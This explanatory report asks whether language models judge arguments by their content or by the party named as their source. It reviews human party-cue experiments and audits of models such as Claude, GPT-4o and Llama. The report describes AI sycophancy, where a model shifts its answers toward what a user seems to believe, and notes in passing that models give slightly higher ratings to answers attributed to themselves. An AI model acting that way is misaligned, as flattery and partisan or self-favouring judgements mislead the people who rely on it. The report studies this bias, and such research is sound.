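# Do language models judge arguments by their content or by the group behind them?

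## What group cues are and how experiments separate them from content

A group cue is information that links a claim to a social group, such as a party, nation or movement. Researchers call it a party cue when it names a political party or its leaders. Political scientists and psychologists have long studied how such cues sway people, who often like a policy more after hearing that their own side backs it. Whether group cues also sway language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now matters because people ask these models to explain policies, grade essays and compare arguments.

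*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated the strength of an argument for keeping Germany's debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.65 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician of the free-market FDP, and 0.60 when the same text was attributed to Saskia Esken, co-chair of the social democratic SPD. For the Esken version, the model's explanation cited a mismatch between the position and the SPD's usual stance on public spending.

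Changing only the name attached to an argument leaves its reasons, and the gaps in them, the same. A reader might fairly doubt that Esken, a social democrat, ever defended the debt brake, or might take her defence as a sign that the case for it is hard to resist. Both thoughts are about the speaker, and neither makes any step in the argument stronger or weaker. A difference of 0.05 in ratings proves little by itself, since the model gave its ratings one after another in a single conversation and earlier answers could have influenced later ones. To learn more, an experimenter has to vary the name and the words separately.

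### Why group names matter to people

Evolutionary psychologists trace the influence of group names to the value of having allies. Tooby (2017), in *Coalitional Instincts*, describes a coalition as a set of individuals whom members or outsiders see as sharing an identity, which includes a readiness to act as a unit and defend joint interests. Tooby and Cosmides (2010), in *Groups in Mind*, argue that because two people can usually beat one, and three can beat two, humans evolved specialised mental programs for cooperating within coalitions and competing between them. On this view, a party name is a coalitional cue that listeners use to work out who is on whose side. Tooby adds that an exaggerated claim signals loyalty better than a plain practical truth, which any honest person might state, because outsiders have no reason to repeat the exaggeration. A political statement can therefore both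 describe the world and signal allegiance.

Pietraszewski, Curry and colleagues (2015), in *Constituents of political cognition*, propose that the mind has an "alliance detection system" that tracks who cooperates with whom and learns which marks predict it. For example, where bandana colour marks gang membership, people learn to sort strangers by bandana, and they stop once the colour no longer predicts who helps whom. To test whether party support works the same way, the researchers showed students photographs of eight people, four wearing a Democratic button and four a Republican one, who between them made 24 statements on subjects such as health care and gun control. The students then took a surprise test on who had said what. They confused members of the same party with one another more often than members of opposite parties, though nobody had told them to keep track of party. When party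 cut across race, they also sorted the speakers less by race. Sorting by sex and by age did not fall, as one would expect if the mind uses race and party, but not sex or age, mainly to guess who is allied with whom.

Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, showed that the most cited experiment in this line of research, a 2001 study of quarrelling basketball teams, had no condition without teams and so could not test the alliance account of race. He also reported that earlier studies using the memory test had relied on a faulty error correction, which makes their exact effect sizes somewhat uncertain. His own experiment included a condition without teams, and sorting by race again fell more than sorting by sex. Extending the account from memory errors to political opinions is more speculative. Pietraszewski and colleagues suggest that people follow party cues partly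 to broadcast an identity, and not just to avoid the effort of reading the policy, but they did not measure opinions about policies. The account also does not carry over directly to a language model, which did not evolve among rival bands. If a model responds to party names, the reason may lie in the human writing it learned from.

### Where a group label can enter a conversation with a model

A language model's behaviour comes from two broad stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of human text, which contains party names alongside what people have written about those parties. Later training pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, point out that raters tend to prefer agreement, so this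 stage plausibly reinforces sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes or seems likely to believe.

People steer a trained model with a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A prompt often has two parts: a system prompt with general instructions, usually from the developer, and the user's message. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave GPT-4o the same 50 reasoning questions twice in exactly the same form, and four answers changed. So if one answer changes when an experimenter swaps a party name, it might have changed without the swap.

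Within a prompt, a group label can describe the author of the claim, the user who is asking, or the model itself.

- **The author.** Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote for or against real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They kept the text of each motion fixed and changed only the party named as its source. This report calls the statement of who made a claim its attribution.
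- **The user.** Törnberg and Schimmel opened survey questions with a short preamble such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." A user identity label of this kind gives the asker's group and no opinion on the matter at hand.
- **The model.** Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, instructed models to answer as a member of a political type, for instance a religious conservative. This is an assigned persona.

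The position of a group cue in the prompt does not determine whether it describes the user or the model's assigned persona. Fu and colleagues put both kinds of description in the system prompt and distinguished them by wording, roughly "I am" for the user and "You are" for the persona. They also separately varied whether the user stated an opinion, since a model given only the label "conservative" has to infer what the user thinks, but does not have to when the prompt includes the user's complaint about new air-quality rules.

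Results for a cue in one place, such as the argument's author, may not hold for a cue in another, such as the user. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) presented the same wrong answers to trivia questions either as the word of a "verified source" or as the belief of a user claiming expertise. Most of the eight models gave more wrong answers when the source was cited. The experiment involved no party or movement, but it gives good reason to test author and user cues separately. Models can also infer a user when the prompt doesn't describe one. When Törnberg and Schimmel had models describe the likely asker of a survey question with no identity cues, 94% of the responses named a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

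### The cue effect, the content effect and their interaction

The standard experiment pairs each of at least two sources with each of at least two texts. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) used this design in its studies of people, pairing a generous and a stringent welfare plan with Democratic or Republican support. For language models, Y(s, t) is the average judgement of text t when the prompt attributes it to source s. With groups L and R and texts A and B, three quantities matter.

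Cue effect on text A = Y(L, A) − Y(R, A)

Content effect under group L = Y(L, A) − Y(L, B)

Cue-by-content interaction = [Y(L, A) − Y(R, A)] − [Y(L, B) − Y(R, B)]

The cue effect is the change in a judgement when only the attributed group changes, and the content effect is the change when only the text changes. The interaction is how much the cue effect differs between the two texts. The numbers below are invented to show how these three measures can differ.

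| | Group L | Group R | Cue effect (L − R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Text B | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Content effect (A − B) | +0.20 | 0.00 | |

Averaged over the two texts, the cue effect is (0.10 − 0.10) / 2 = 0. The average content effect is (0.20 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.10, and the interaction is 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20. The name changes each text's score by 0.10, as much as the average difference between the texts. Because these changes go in opposite directions, a study that published only the average cue effect would wrongly conclude that names make no difference. The name also determines whether A beats B, since A scores 0.20 higher under L and the two tie under R.

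Loi explains that a general preference for one group, a difference in quality between the texts, or both together cannot produce an interaction, meaning a cue effect that changes with the text. If a model only favored group L, it would add roughly the same bonus to every text from L, and the cue effect would be the same for A and B. If text A were simply better, it would score higher under both names. One possible explanation for an interaction is source-position fit, or how well a claim matches what people would expect that source to say. In the invented table, A might be L's usual position and B might be R's, and the model might lower each text's score when it is attributed to the other group.

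Factors other than fit could also explain an interaction between text and group. Loi notes that his studies did not vary a source's familiarity, credibility or specialist knowledge independently of its expected position, so a model might rate a group higher on one topic because the group knows that topic. The scale can also create an interaction by itself. If text A already scores 0.98, a friendly name can barely raise its score, but it could raise text B's score of 0.50 much more.

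Interactions also take more ratings to measure than average effects. Suppose each of the four cells holds n independent ratings with standard deviation σ. The average cue effect then has a standard error of σ/√n, and the interaction has a standard error of 2σ/√n, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many ratings. A small study that finds no interaction may have had too few ratings to detect one.

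### Penalties, bonuses and the question put to the model

Comparing a text's scores under two names measures only the gap between them. If a text scores 0.70 under L and 0.60 under R, the model may have raised the score for L, lowered it for R, or done some of each. Telling these apart requires a blind condition, in which the model rates the same text with no author named. If the blind text scores 0.60, L's name raised the score by 0.10; if it scores 0.70, R's name lowered it by 0.10. In Loi's debt-brake conversation, the text scored 0.65 both with no author named and under Lindner's name, and lower under Esken's. This suggests that Esken's name lowered the score, though the evidence is a single conversation. His later and much larger experiment, which collected each rating in a separate request, had no blind condition, so it can measure only the gaps between names.

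Satla and Nagaraj used an anonymous condition to separate a bonus for a model's own work from a penalty for another model's. They had models rate identical answers for reliability on a seven-point scale, with each answer attributed to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Averaged over 40 model versions, an answer scored about 0.105 points higher when attributed to the model itself than when attributed to another model. Compared with the anonymous version, attribution to the model itself raised the score by about 0.058, and attribution to another model lowered it by about 0.047. Both effects are tiny on a seven-point scale, and the uncertainty range for the second includes zero, so the penalty may not exist.

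For votes, Chen and colleagues turn the same comparison into an index. They code a vote for a motion as 1 and a vote against as 0, subtract the vote the model cast when the prompt named no party from the vote it cast when the prompt named party x, and average over all n motions:

Entity Bias Index for party x = (1/n) × Σ [vote with party x named − vote with no party named] × 100%

A negative value means that naming the party reduces support for its motions. The index is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If naming a party turned ten votes in a hundred against its motions and six in favour (invented numbers again), the index would be −4%, although sixteen votes had changed.

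The blind text can also carry group information. A reader who sees an unsigned defence of the debt brake may well imagine that a fiscal conservative wrote it, and a model trained on thousands of such texts could make a similar guess. The blind condition is a common reference point, but it does not guarantee that the model judges content alone.

The wording of the task matters as much as the design, because "Do you agree?", "How strong is this argument?" and "Is this text left-wing or right-wing?" measure different things. An economist can grade an essay that argues for abolishing the debt brake as excellent and still want to keep the rule, so agreement and perceived strength can differ without any bias. The votes that Chen and colleagues collected measure agreement, while Loi's ratings measure strength. In classification, the author's party can be legitimate evidence of what the text means.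 A vague sentence about giving families more choice of school may mean vouchers from one party and better-funded state schools from another, so a model that changes its label when the party changes may have read the sentence correctly. The same shift in a score for the quality of the argument would need a different justification.

An author's name can affect two judgements of the same answer differently. Satla and Nagaraj also asked models whether they would correct wrong answers. In the matched comparison at the same temperature, all 34 versions with usable data corrected every wrong answer, whether the prompt called it their own or another model's.

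## Experiments on people: how far party labels outweigh policy content

The best-known evidence that party labels can outweigh policy content comes from Cohen's four studies of American students. For the first, he picked 48 liberals, who were strong Democrats and favoured welfare, and 31 conservatives, who were strong Republicans and generally opposed it. He told them he was studying memory for the news and gave each an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal.

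The generous version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and day care, and a guaranteed job at the end. The stringent version paid $250 a month for a lifetime maximum of 18 months, with partial medical insurance and none of the other benefits. No real American programme at the time was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Cohen also varied which party supported the plan. In some copies, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and in the others the figures were reversed. Students rated their own support from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

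| Version of the report | Liberals' support | Conservatives' support |
|---|---|---|
| Generous plan, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent plan, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous plan, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent plan, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals rated the two plans 5.46 on average when Democrats were in favour and 3.15 when Republicans were. Conservatives rated them 2.69 when Democrats were in favour and 5.49 when Republicans were. Changing the party in favour shifted the average rating by 2.3 points among liberals and 2.8 among conservatives, on a scale with a six-point range.

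Cohen concluded that once students knew where the parties stood, the plan's content had no persuasive effect left, which is a little stronger than his figures support. When Republicans backed the plan, liberals and conservatives both preferred the generous version, by about 1.2 points. When Democrats backed it, both groups leaned towards the stringent version by roughly half a point, though this difference was only marginally significant. So the students did take in what the plan offered, but the usual ideological preference, liberals for more welfare and conservatives for less, disappeared. The effect of content reversed depending on which party backed the plan (a cue-by-content interaction), so the two effects mostly cancel in the average.

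Cohen had not predicted this pattern. He suggested that people may trust a party more when it argues against its expected bias, or may just like moderates. A mismatch between party and position helped the proposal in his experiment, but in Loi's debt-brake conversation, Claude scored the argument lowest when it was attributed to the politician whose party usually opposes it.

In his second study, Cohen checked that students had an ideological preference that party labels could override. He gave 54 liberals a welfare plan with either no party named or the backing of a party that would not be expected to support it. They preferred the generous plan (4.75) to the stringent one (3.31) when no party was named, but with the labels they preferred the stringent plan backed by Democrats (5.00) to the generous plan backed by Republicans (3.20). Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about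 welfare followed the party just as much as those who did not.

One weakness of both studies is that the news reports also quoted politicians. In the first study's Democratic version, for example, a Democrat praised the plan for lightening the burden on the poor and accused Republicans of blaming victims. A student could have responded to that argument rather than to the party's position. Cohen therefore ran a smaller experiment in which 29 liberals read the generous plan without any quotations. Support was 5.20 when the report named no party and 4.07 when it said that Democrats opposed the plan, so the label still mattered. This drop of 1.1 points is smaller than the 2.3 points in the first study, but the earlier figure compares opposition with support, not with a report that named no party.

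In the third study, Cohen showed 31 conservatives both plans side by side. This ruled out the possibility that a liberal who read that Democrats wanted to pay $250 a month had assumed that Republicans wanted to pay even less. With no labels, the conservatives preferred the stringent plan, 4.71 to 3.00. When they read that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the stringent one, they preferred the generous plan, 5.00 to 3.57. The students who saw labels reported reading just as carefully as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details of the plans (9.8 against 10.1).

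### How a label changes what people think a policy is

Cohen proposed that a party label changes what people take a policy to be, which would explain why they follow the party even when they have read the policy. He drew on experiments from the 1940s by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who told some students that their peers thought well of "politicians" and others that their peers thought badly of them. The first group pictured statesmen such as Franklin Roosevelt and the second pictured corrupt local officials, so the two groups had rated different kinds of people under the same word.

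In his fourth study, Cohen gave 49 liberal students a report on a job training programme for people on welfare. Half the students read only about the programme, and the other half also read that Democrats opposed it and Republicans supported it. Average support was 4.97 in the first group and 3.67 in the second. Cohen then asked each student to write an editorial that they believed a policy institute would use to advise policymakers. In the group without party information, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of the other group wrote against it.

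Two coders then read the editorials without knowing which report each student had seen. Among students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme, 54% described it as mostly harsh, for example by saying it would push people into menial work, compared with 16% in the other group. Students who saw no party information gave about equal weight to personal responsibility and to helping the needy. Those who knew that Democrats were opposed put more weight on helping the needy, which made it easier to reject a programme that required people to work.

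The effect of the party label on support disappeared when Cohen adjusted statistically for how conservative the programme seemed, how positive the students' thoughts about it were, and how much their editorials stressed individual responsibility. This fits his account but does not prove it. Students gave their opinions and reasons in the same session, so some may have rejected the programme first and found reasons afterwards.

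Cohen reports in a footnote that he tested two versions of the job training report, one with vague appeals to principle and one with scientific evidence that the programme worked, and asked students how strong the arguments were. Democratic opposition lowered their ratings of the vague arguments but not of the scientific evidence, yet support for the programme fell in both versions. The students could recognise a strong argument for a policy that their party opposed and still oppose the policy. This matters for studies of language models because an experimenter who used the scientific version and asked only about the quality of the evidence would have missed the large effect on support.

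Hardly any of the students thought that the party had influenced them. In the first study, they rated the influence of the plan's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, their own philosophy of government at 5.88, and the views of "the typical Democrat or Republican" at 3.25. In the fourth study, students who had read that Democrats opposed the programme rated the influence of its details higher than the other students did (6.00 against 5.19). They thought party lawmakers had more effect on other people, rating it at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for the average Democrat at their university and 5.61 for the average Republican.

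Embarrassment seems unlikely to explain all of this, because Cohen got the same denial in the small experiment without quotations, where students sealed their answers in unmarked envelopes. The students may have been honest in saying that they had thought about the details, but not have noticed that the label had supplied some of them.

### Bullock's larger experiments and the problem of comparison

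The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) describes two experiments that had the opposite result. Bullock recruited 2,473 American adults for the first and 3,713 for the second, and gave them far more policy detail to read. Ten of the 16 paragraphs in his news article described changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In the first experiment, the changes either expanded the programme in Wisconsin or cut it. The expansion included raising the income limit for a single parent of two from $1,334 to $2,184 a month, abolishing co-payments and adding dental care for many patients. Some readers saw no party labels. Others read that most Democratic legislators had voted for the bill and most Republicans against it, or the reverse.

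Unlike Cohen, Bullock kept the arguments for and against each bill the same whichever party made them. In the version where Republicans backed the expansion, they said it would protect disabled and elderly people, just as Democrats did in the other version. Any difference in support between the two versions therefore comes from the parties' names and positions, not from the quality of their arguments.

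Switching the policy from expansion to cuts moved attitudes by 21% to 28% of the scale, compared with 9% to 11% for reversing the parties. On this evidence, the content of the policy mattered more than twice as much as the party label. Bullock did agree with Cohen that readers who saw the labels did not process the policy less thoroughly.

Bullock also looked at whether earlier research could have settled the matter, and mostly it could not. He found eleven published articles on experiments that varied both a party cue and something else. Only six varied the policy, or a candidate's position on it, in a way that allowed an estimate of its effect. The other five provided no estimate of a content effect to compare with the cue effect. Slothuus and de Vreese, for example, found in 2010 that party cues moved Danish adults' support by 13% of the scale on home care for the elderly and 20% on a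 trade agreement. These are sizeable effects, but the experimenters did not also vary the content of the care policy or the trade agreement, so the results don't show whether content matters more than party labels.

The relative effects of party cues and policy content vary widely among the six studies that allowed a comparison. Berinsky (2009) varied the parties' positions on military intervention in South Korea, the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties. Arceneaux (2008) varied a candidate's party and his stand on an issue. Riggle and colleagues (1992) varied candidates' parties and voting records, sometimes showing students one candidate and sometimes two rivals. The table gives Bullock's estimates for these studies and for the Medicaid and welfare experiments, as percentages of the scale.

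| Subject of the experiment | Policy information | Effect of party cue | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid expansion or cuts | 10 paragraphs | 9–11% | 21–28% |
| Generous or stringent welfare | 1–2 paragraphs | 25–43% | 15–21% |
| Intervention in South Korea | 1–3 sentences | 12–22% | 5–12% |
| A candidate's stand on an issue | 2–3 sentences | 17% or 27%, by issue | 4% or 28%, by issue |
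| One candidate's voting record | One line on each of six policies | 3% | 23% |
| Two rivals' voting records | One line on each of six policies | 10% | 1–2% |

The last two rows come from the same article. When students read about a single candidate, his record mattered to them nearly eight times as much as his party. When there were two rivals, party mattered at least five times as much as the record. American students did not become more partisan between the two tasks, so the ratio of cue to content depends partly on the people and partly on the experiment.

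Some of this is plain arithmetic. Suppose that reversing the party label moves support by C points, and that every extra $100 a month in benefits moves it by b points. For two plans that differ by d hundred dollars, the ratio is

cue effect / content effect = C / (b × d)

With invented values of C = 1 and b = 0.25, plans that are $200 apart have a content effect of 0.5, so the label counts twice as much as the content. If the plans are $800 apart, the content effect is 2 and the label counts half as much as the content. The people are equally partisan in both cases, and only the experimenter's choice of plans has changed. Real opinions may not follow a straight line, but the same problem arises with any pair of texts, including the pairs researchers now give to language models.

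The amount of detail also affects b. A reader who learns only that a plan would "reform" welfare has little to react to except the party's name. Bullock's readers had ten paragraphs that included income limits and prices, so they could work out who would gain.

This cannot explain the whole gap between Cohen and Bullock, because policy content had about as large an effect in Cohen's studies as in Bullock's. Without party labels, Cohen's liberals preferred the generous plan by 1.44 points, or 24% of the scale, and his conservatives in the side-by-side study preferred the stringent one by 1.71 points, or 29%. The cue effects differed much more, at 25% to 43% in Cohen's studies and 9% to 11% in Bullock's. Cohen had chosen extremely partisan students who felt strongly about welfare, and his politicians' quotations strengthened the cue. Bullock used a broad sample of adults and kept the arguments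 constant. Any of these differences could have shrunk the effect, as could Bullock's longer article, but they all changed at once, so no one can say how much each contributed. Bullock's figures are the better estimate for ordinary readers with a reasonable amount of information, because he had thousands of participants and Cohen had dozens.

### Following one's own side or rejecting the other

Cohen's reports gave both parties' positions, so a liberal who learned that Democrats supported a plan also learned that Republicans opposed it. Cohen acknowledged that he therefore could not tell whether students were following their own party or reacting against the other.

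*Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, 2012) tested how a candidate's support affected opinions of a policy during the 2008 presidential campaign. It asked Americans about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position, so either man could truthfully be named as a supporter. One group read only the policy, another learned that Obama supported it, and a third learned that McCain did. Democrats who learned of Obama's support were no more favorable to the policy than Democrats who read no name, and McCain's support likewise did not make Republicans more favorable. But Democrats were more likely to oppose a policy when McCain backed it, as were Republicans when Obama did.

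He found the same asymmetry with President Bush, whose endorsement pushed Democrats away without attracting Republicans. His comparison of leaders with party labels suggested that the leaders' names, rather than the party labels, polarised people, so it is risky to treat "Obama" and "the Democrats" as interchangeable cues.

The absence of any pull from one's own side is harder to interpret than the push from the other. A Republican in the autumn of 2008 may already have known or guessed where McCain stood, in which case naming him added no information. The push also does not appear in every experiment. Hertz (2021) repeated an experiment by Fowler and Howell that varied the federal minimum wage a party leader supported. For every extra dollar the leader proposed, people wanted a minimum wage 22 cents higher, whether the leader belonged to their own party or the other one.

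The difference may come from how the question was asked. People asked to name a dollar amount may take any politician's figure as a hint about what is reasonable, or may just start from the last number they read. Nicholson's participants had to decide whether they were for or against something, which makes it easier to take sides. Cues had an effect in both cases, but only Nicholson found one in the direction people usually mean by partisan bias.

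### Strong and weak arguments when the parties are far apart

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2012), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, kept two policies fixed and varied the quality of the arguments on each side, whereas Bullock varied the policy and held the arguments constant. One was offshore oil and gas drilling in the Atlantic and the eastern Gulf of Mexico. The other was the DREAM Act, a bill that would give some immigrants who had come to the United States illegally as children a path to citizenship.

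The researchers first asked 138 people to rate a range of arguments, so that they would not have to rely on their own sense of which were strong. People were convinced by the argument that more oil would mean lower prices and more jobs, but not by the argument that drilling leads to new technology. Among the arguments against drilling, they found the danger to workers and sea life much more convincing than the burden of regulation. Democrats and Republicans agreed about which arguments were strong.

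The main experiment had 646 participants, all of whom identified with or leaned towards one of the two parties. Everyone outside the control group read one argument for each policy and one against. Different versions of the text covered every combination of strong and weak arguments, and a third of the versions named no party. The rest described Republicans as favouring drilling and Democrats as opposing it, with the sides reversed for the DREAM Act. These versions also described the parties either as "not too far apart", with members on both sides, or as far apart and internally united.

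People followed the stronger argument when no party was named. When a strong argument for drilling was paired with a weak one against it, support rose by nearly 19% among Democrats and 14% among Republicans, compared with the control group. When the two arguments were equally strong or equally weak, opinions hardly changed.

Naming the parties changed little when they seemed close together. Democrats who read a strong Republican argument for drilling and a weak Democratic argument against it became 15% more supportive of drilling. Republicans who read a strong Democratic argument became nearly 11% less supportive. Party mattered mainly when the arguments were equally strong. Republicans who read two strong arguments moved about 10% towards their party's position.

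When the text described the parties as far apart, the stronger argument no longer prevailed. Democrats who read the same strong Republican argument and the same weak Democratic one became almost 13% less supportive of drilling. Their response differed by 28 percentage points between the two descriptions of the parties, although the policy, the arguments and the parties' positions were the same in both. People who read the polarised version consistently judged their own party's argument more effective, even if people had called it weak when it had no party label. They also tended to attach more importance to the opinions they formed.

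This last result goes further than Cohen's footnote, in which support for the job training programme fell but ratings of the evidence for it did not. One possible reason is that Cohen's strong version contained scientific findings, while the arguments about drilling were short claims that left more room for interpretation.

The swing is striking, but the individual percentages are imprecise. Dividing 646 people among 13 conditions leaves about 50 in each, or some 25 from each party, so a few unusual answers could change a percentage noticeably. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure because it appeared on two unrelated policies. Druckman and colleagues also never had a party take an unexpected position. Participants could have known where the parties stood on drilling without being told, in which case removing the labels didn't fully hide the parties' positions.

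A much larger experiment suggests that partisans still take in arguments against their own leader's position. In 2023, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand reported on 4,531 Americans and 24 policy issues. Some participants read a persuasive message with arguments and evidence, some learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position, and some did both. The leaders' positions often moved people more than the messages did, but the messages were about as persuasive whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. Participants seem to have added the two pieces of information together.

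A cue can therefore have a large effect without reducing the effect of content. Suppose a message raises support by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6 (invented numbers). Someone who gets both ends up 2 points lower, but without the message their support would have fallen by the full 6. To find out whether knowing the leader's view makes people less receptive to the message, a researcher has to compare the message's effect with and without the cue, as Tappin and his colleagues did. Their result shows that people who read an ordinary statement of the leader's view can usually still learn from the other side. It does not rule out that a vivid description of party conflict, like the one in the drilling experiment, makes people less receptive.

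### Loyalty or a reasonable guess

Researchers offer two explanations for why people follow party cues. One is loyalty, where people take a position because it is their party's and adjust their view of the facts to fit. The other is inference, where people with limited time and knowledge treat the party's support as evidence of what the policy would do. For example, a voter who knows that her party usually shares her aims can learn something about a bill she has never read from the party's position on it. Both explanations predict that party labels will shift opinions, so such a shift alone is not evidence for one over the other.

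The main evidence for loyalty comes from *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018). In most American experiments, a Republican who adopts a Republican position might be obeying the party or might be a conservative who would have held that view anyway. Donald Trump had made both conservative and liberal statements about policy, so the study could separate these explanations by showing people real statements of both kinds. Someone with firm conservative principles should accept the conservative statements and reject the liberal ones, but many Republicans followed Trump in either direction. The most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives.

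That last group's behavior is hard to explain by principle, since these people described themselves as conservative but accepted liberal policies from a president they trusted. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty moves opinion more than ideology does. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?*, a follow-up to their work, notes that they also found a similar but weaker effect of Obama's positions on Democrats.

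The role of knowledge suggests the opposite. If people who know little about politics rely most on the president's position, they may be using it in place of information they lack. Cohen found no such difference among his students, but this null result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because he measured knowledge by asking them how much they knew about welfare, and nearly all of them were committed partisans.

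Bullock's experiments are also easier to reconcile with inference. A voter who uses the party as a substitute for information should rely on it less when she has ten paragraphs about the policy, and the party cues had only modest effects. Inference also fits the low-polarisation half of the drilling experiment, in which people followed the better argument and turned to the party only when the arguments gave no clear answer. Even the polarised half can be read as inference, an interpretation that Druckman and his colleagues credit to the political scientist Gabriel Lenz. Members of a party that is united and far from its opponents are probably more certain of their position, and a more certain source deserves more weight. But this does not explain why participants began to rate their own party's weak arguments as more effective than the other side's strong ones. A party's certainty may be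 evidence about whether to support drilling, but it does not make a weak argument about regulation any stronger.

Cohen's fourth study gives more support than he allowed to the idea that people use party labels to infer missing details of a policy. The report on job training did not say what kind of jobs people would get. A liberal who knew that Democrats opposed the programme had some reason to suspect that the jobs were bad, because Democrats would probably not oppose good jobs for the poor. The third study is harder to explain this way. The conservatives saw the payments and time limits of both welfare plans, and still changed their preference when the labels changed. They might have supposed that Republican lawmakers knew of consequences that the report left out, but that would be a lot to infer from a party label.

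Motives also matter, at least in some settings. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) asked people about an energy law. They found that explicitly asking people to form an accurate opinion changed how much party commitment influenced their view of the law, as did telling them that some members of both parties supported it. If people were already trying to infer the truth from the party's position, asking them to be accurate should have made little difference.

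Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked people from opposing ideological groups how far they agreed with aphorisms that do not normally divide such groups, and varied the source of each aphorism. People agreed more when the source was on their own side. Loyalty is a more natural explanation here than in the policy studies, because an aphorism has no hidden policy details for people to infer from its source. But people can also interpret a vague saying differently depending on who says it, as Asch's students did with the word "politicians".

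Both dislike and reasoning about a policy's aims can lead people to reject what the other party supports. Nicholson attributed this rejection to dislike of the opposing party's leaders. But a Democrat could also reason that a policy McCain likes probably serves aims she does not share. *Affect or Ideology*, a conference paper on this question, used a causal forest, a statistical method that searches the data for characteristics that make an effect larger or smaller. It found that people's feelings towards the parties and their ideology both helped to predict how they responded to cues from the other side.

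In nearly all these experiments, people trust the party they are loyal to, so changing the label cannot separate the effect of trust from that of loyalty. A better test would keep the party the same and change the reason for its position. If a voter learns that her party supports a bill because of pressure from lobbyists, its support is much weaker evidence that the bill serves her aims. A voter who was using the party's position as evidence should then give it less weight, while one who was following it out of loyalty would have little reason to.

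## Human party-cue experiments repeated on language models

A party name can sway people even when they are only asked to describe a text. Political scientists who study election manifestos often have coders label hundreds of sentences, for example as friendly or hostile to immigration. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested whether the labels depend on which party the coder thinks wrote the sentence. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos of 1986 to 2013 and deleted everything that identified the author. Ten coders then labelled all 200 as positive, negative, or "neutral or unclear". Some statements were unsigned, and others had a randomly chosen party added, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." The other parties were the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the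 centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) and the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ).

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all now long out of date. The published version, *LLMs as annotators* (2025), adds further tests. Each human coder saw only one version of each statement, but each model labelled all five, in a fresh session each time. The researchers set the temperature to 0, repeated everything ten times and kept the most common label.

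Both teams used ordered logistic regression to estimate how much adding a party's name to an unsigned statement shifts the odds of a more positive label. A coefficient of zero means no shift. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the factor by which the name multiplies the odds, shown here in brackets.

| Party named | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 (× 2.9) | 2.19 (× 8.9) |
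| Social Democrats | 0.00 (× 1.0) | 1.03 (× 2.8) |
| People's Party | −0.09 (× 0.9) | −0.37 (× 0.7) |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 (× 0.45) | −2.77 (× 0.06) |

Only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party had a detectable effect on people. (The abstract of the original article reverses the Freedom Party result, apparently by mistake.) All four party names had a detectable effect on the models, always in the direction of the party's reputation.

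The published article also expresses the models' shifts as probabilities. Naming the Greens made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely, naming the Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely, and naming the Freedom Party made a negative label 17.2 points more likely. These figures are not directly comparable with the 22 points by which the Greens' name raised positive labels among people, because they were calculated differently. The 13.9 is an average over all the statements, including many that read as plainly friendly or hostile whichever party is named. Using the method applied to people, the 2024 version puts the Greens effect at 45.6 points for a statement of average leaning, about twice the human figure. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the coefficients imply that such a statement had about a 14% chance of a positive label with no party named and a 60% chance with the Greens named.

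The finding about centrist parties is less certain than it looks in the table. Random disagreement shrinks a logistic coefficient, and the human labels probably contain more of it, since each is one person's reading while each model label is the majority of ten runs. For the Greens and the Freedom Party, the human coefficients are roughly a third to a half of the models'. If the same ratio held for the Social Democrats, the human coefficient would be between 0.3 and 0.5. The estimate is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.20, which makes 0.5 unlikely but leaves 0.3 possible. The models did react to the Social Democrats' name, but the human experiment was too small to show that people don't react to it at all.

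### When a party's name helps to interpret a sentence

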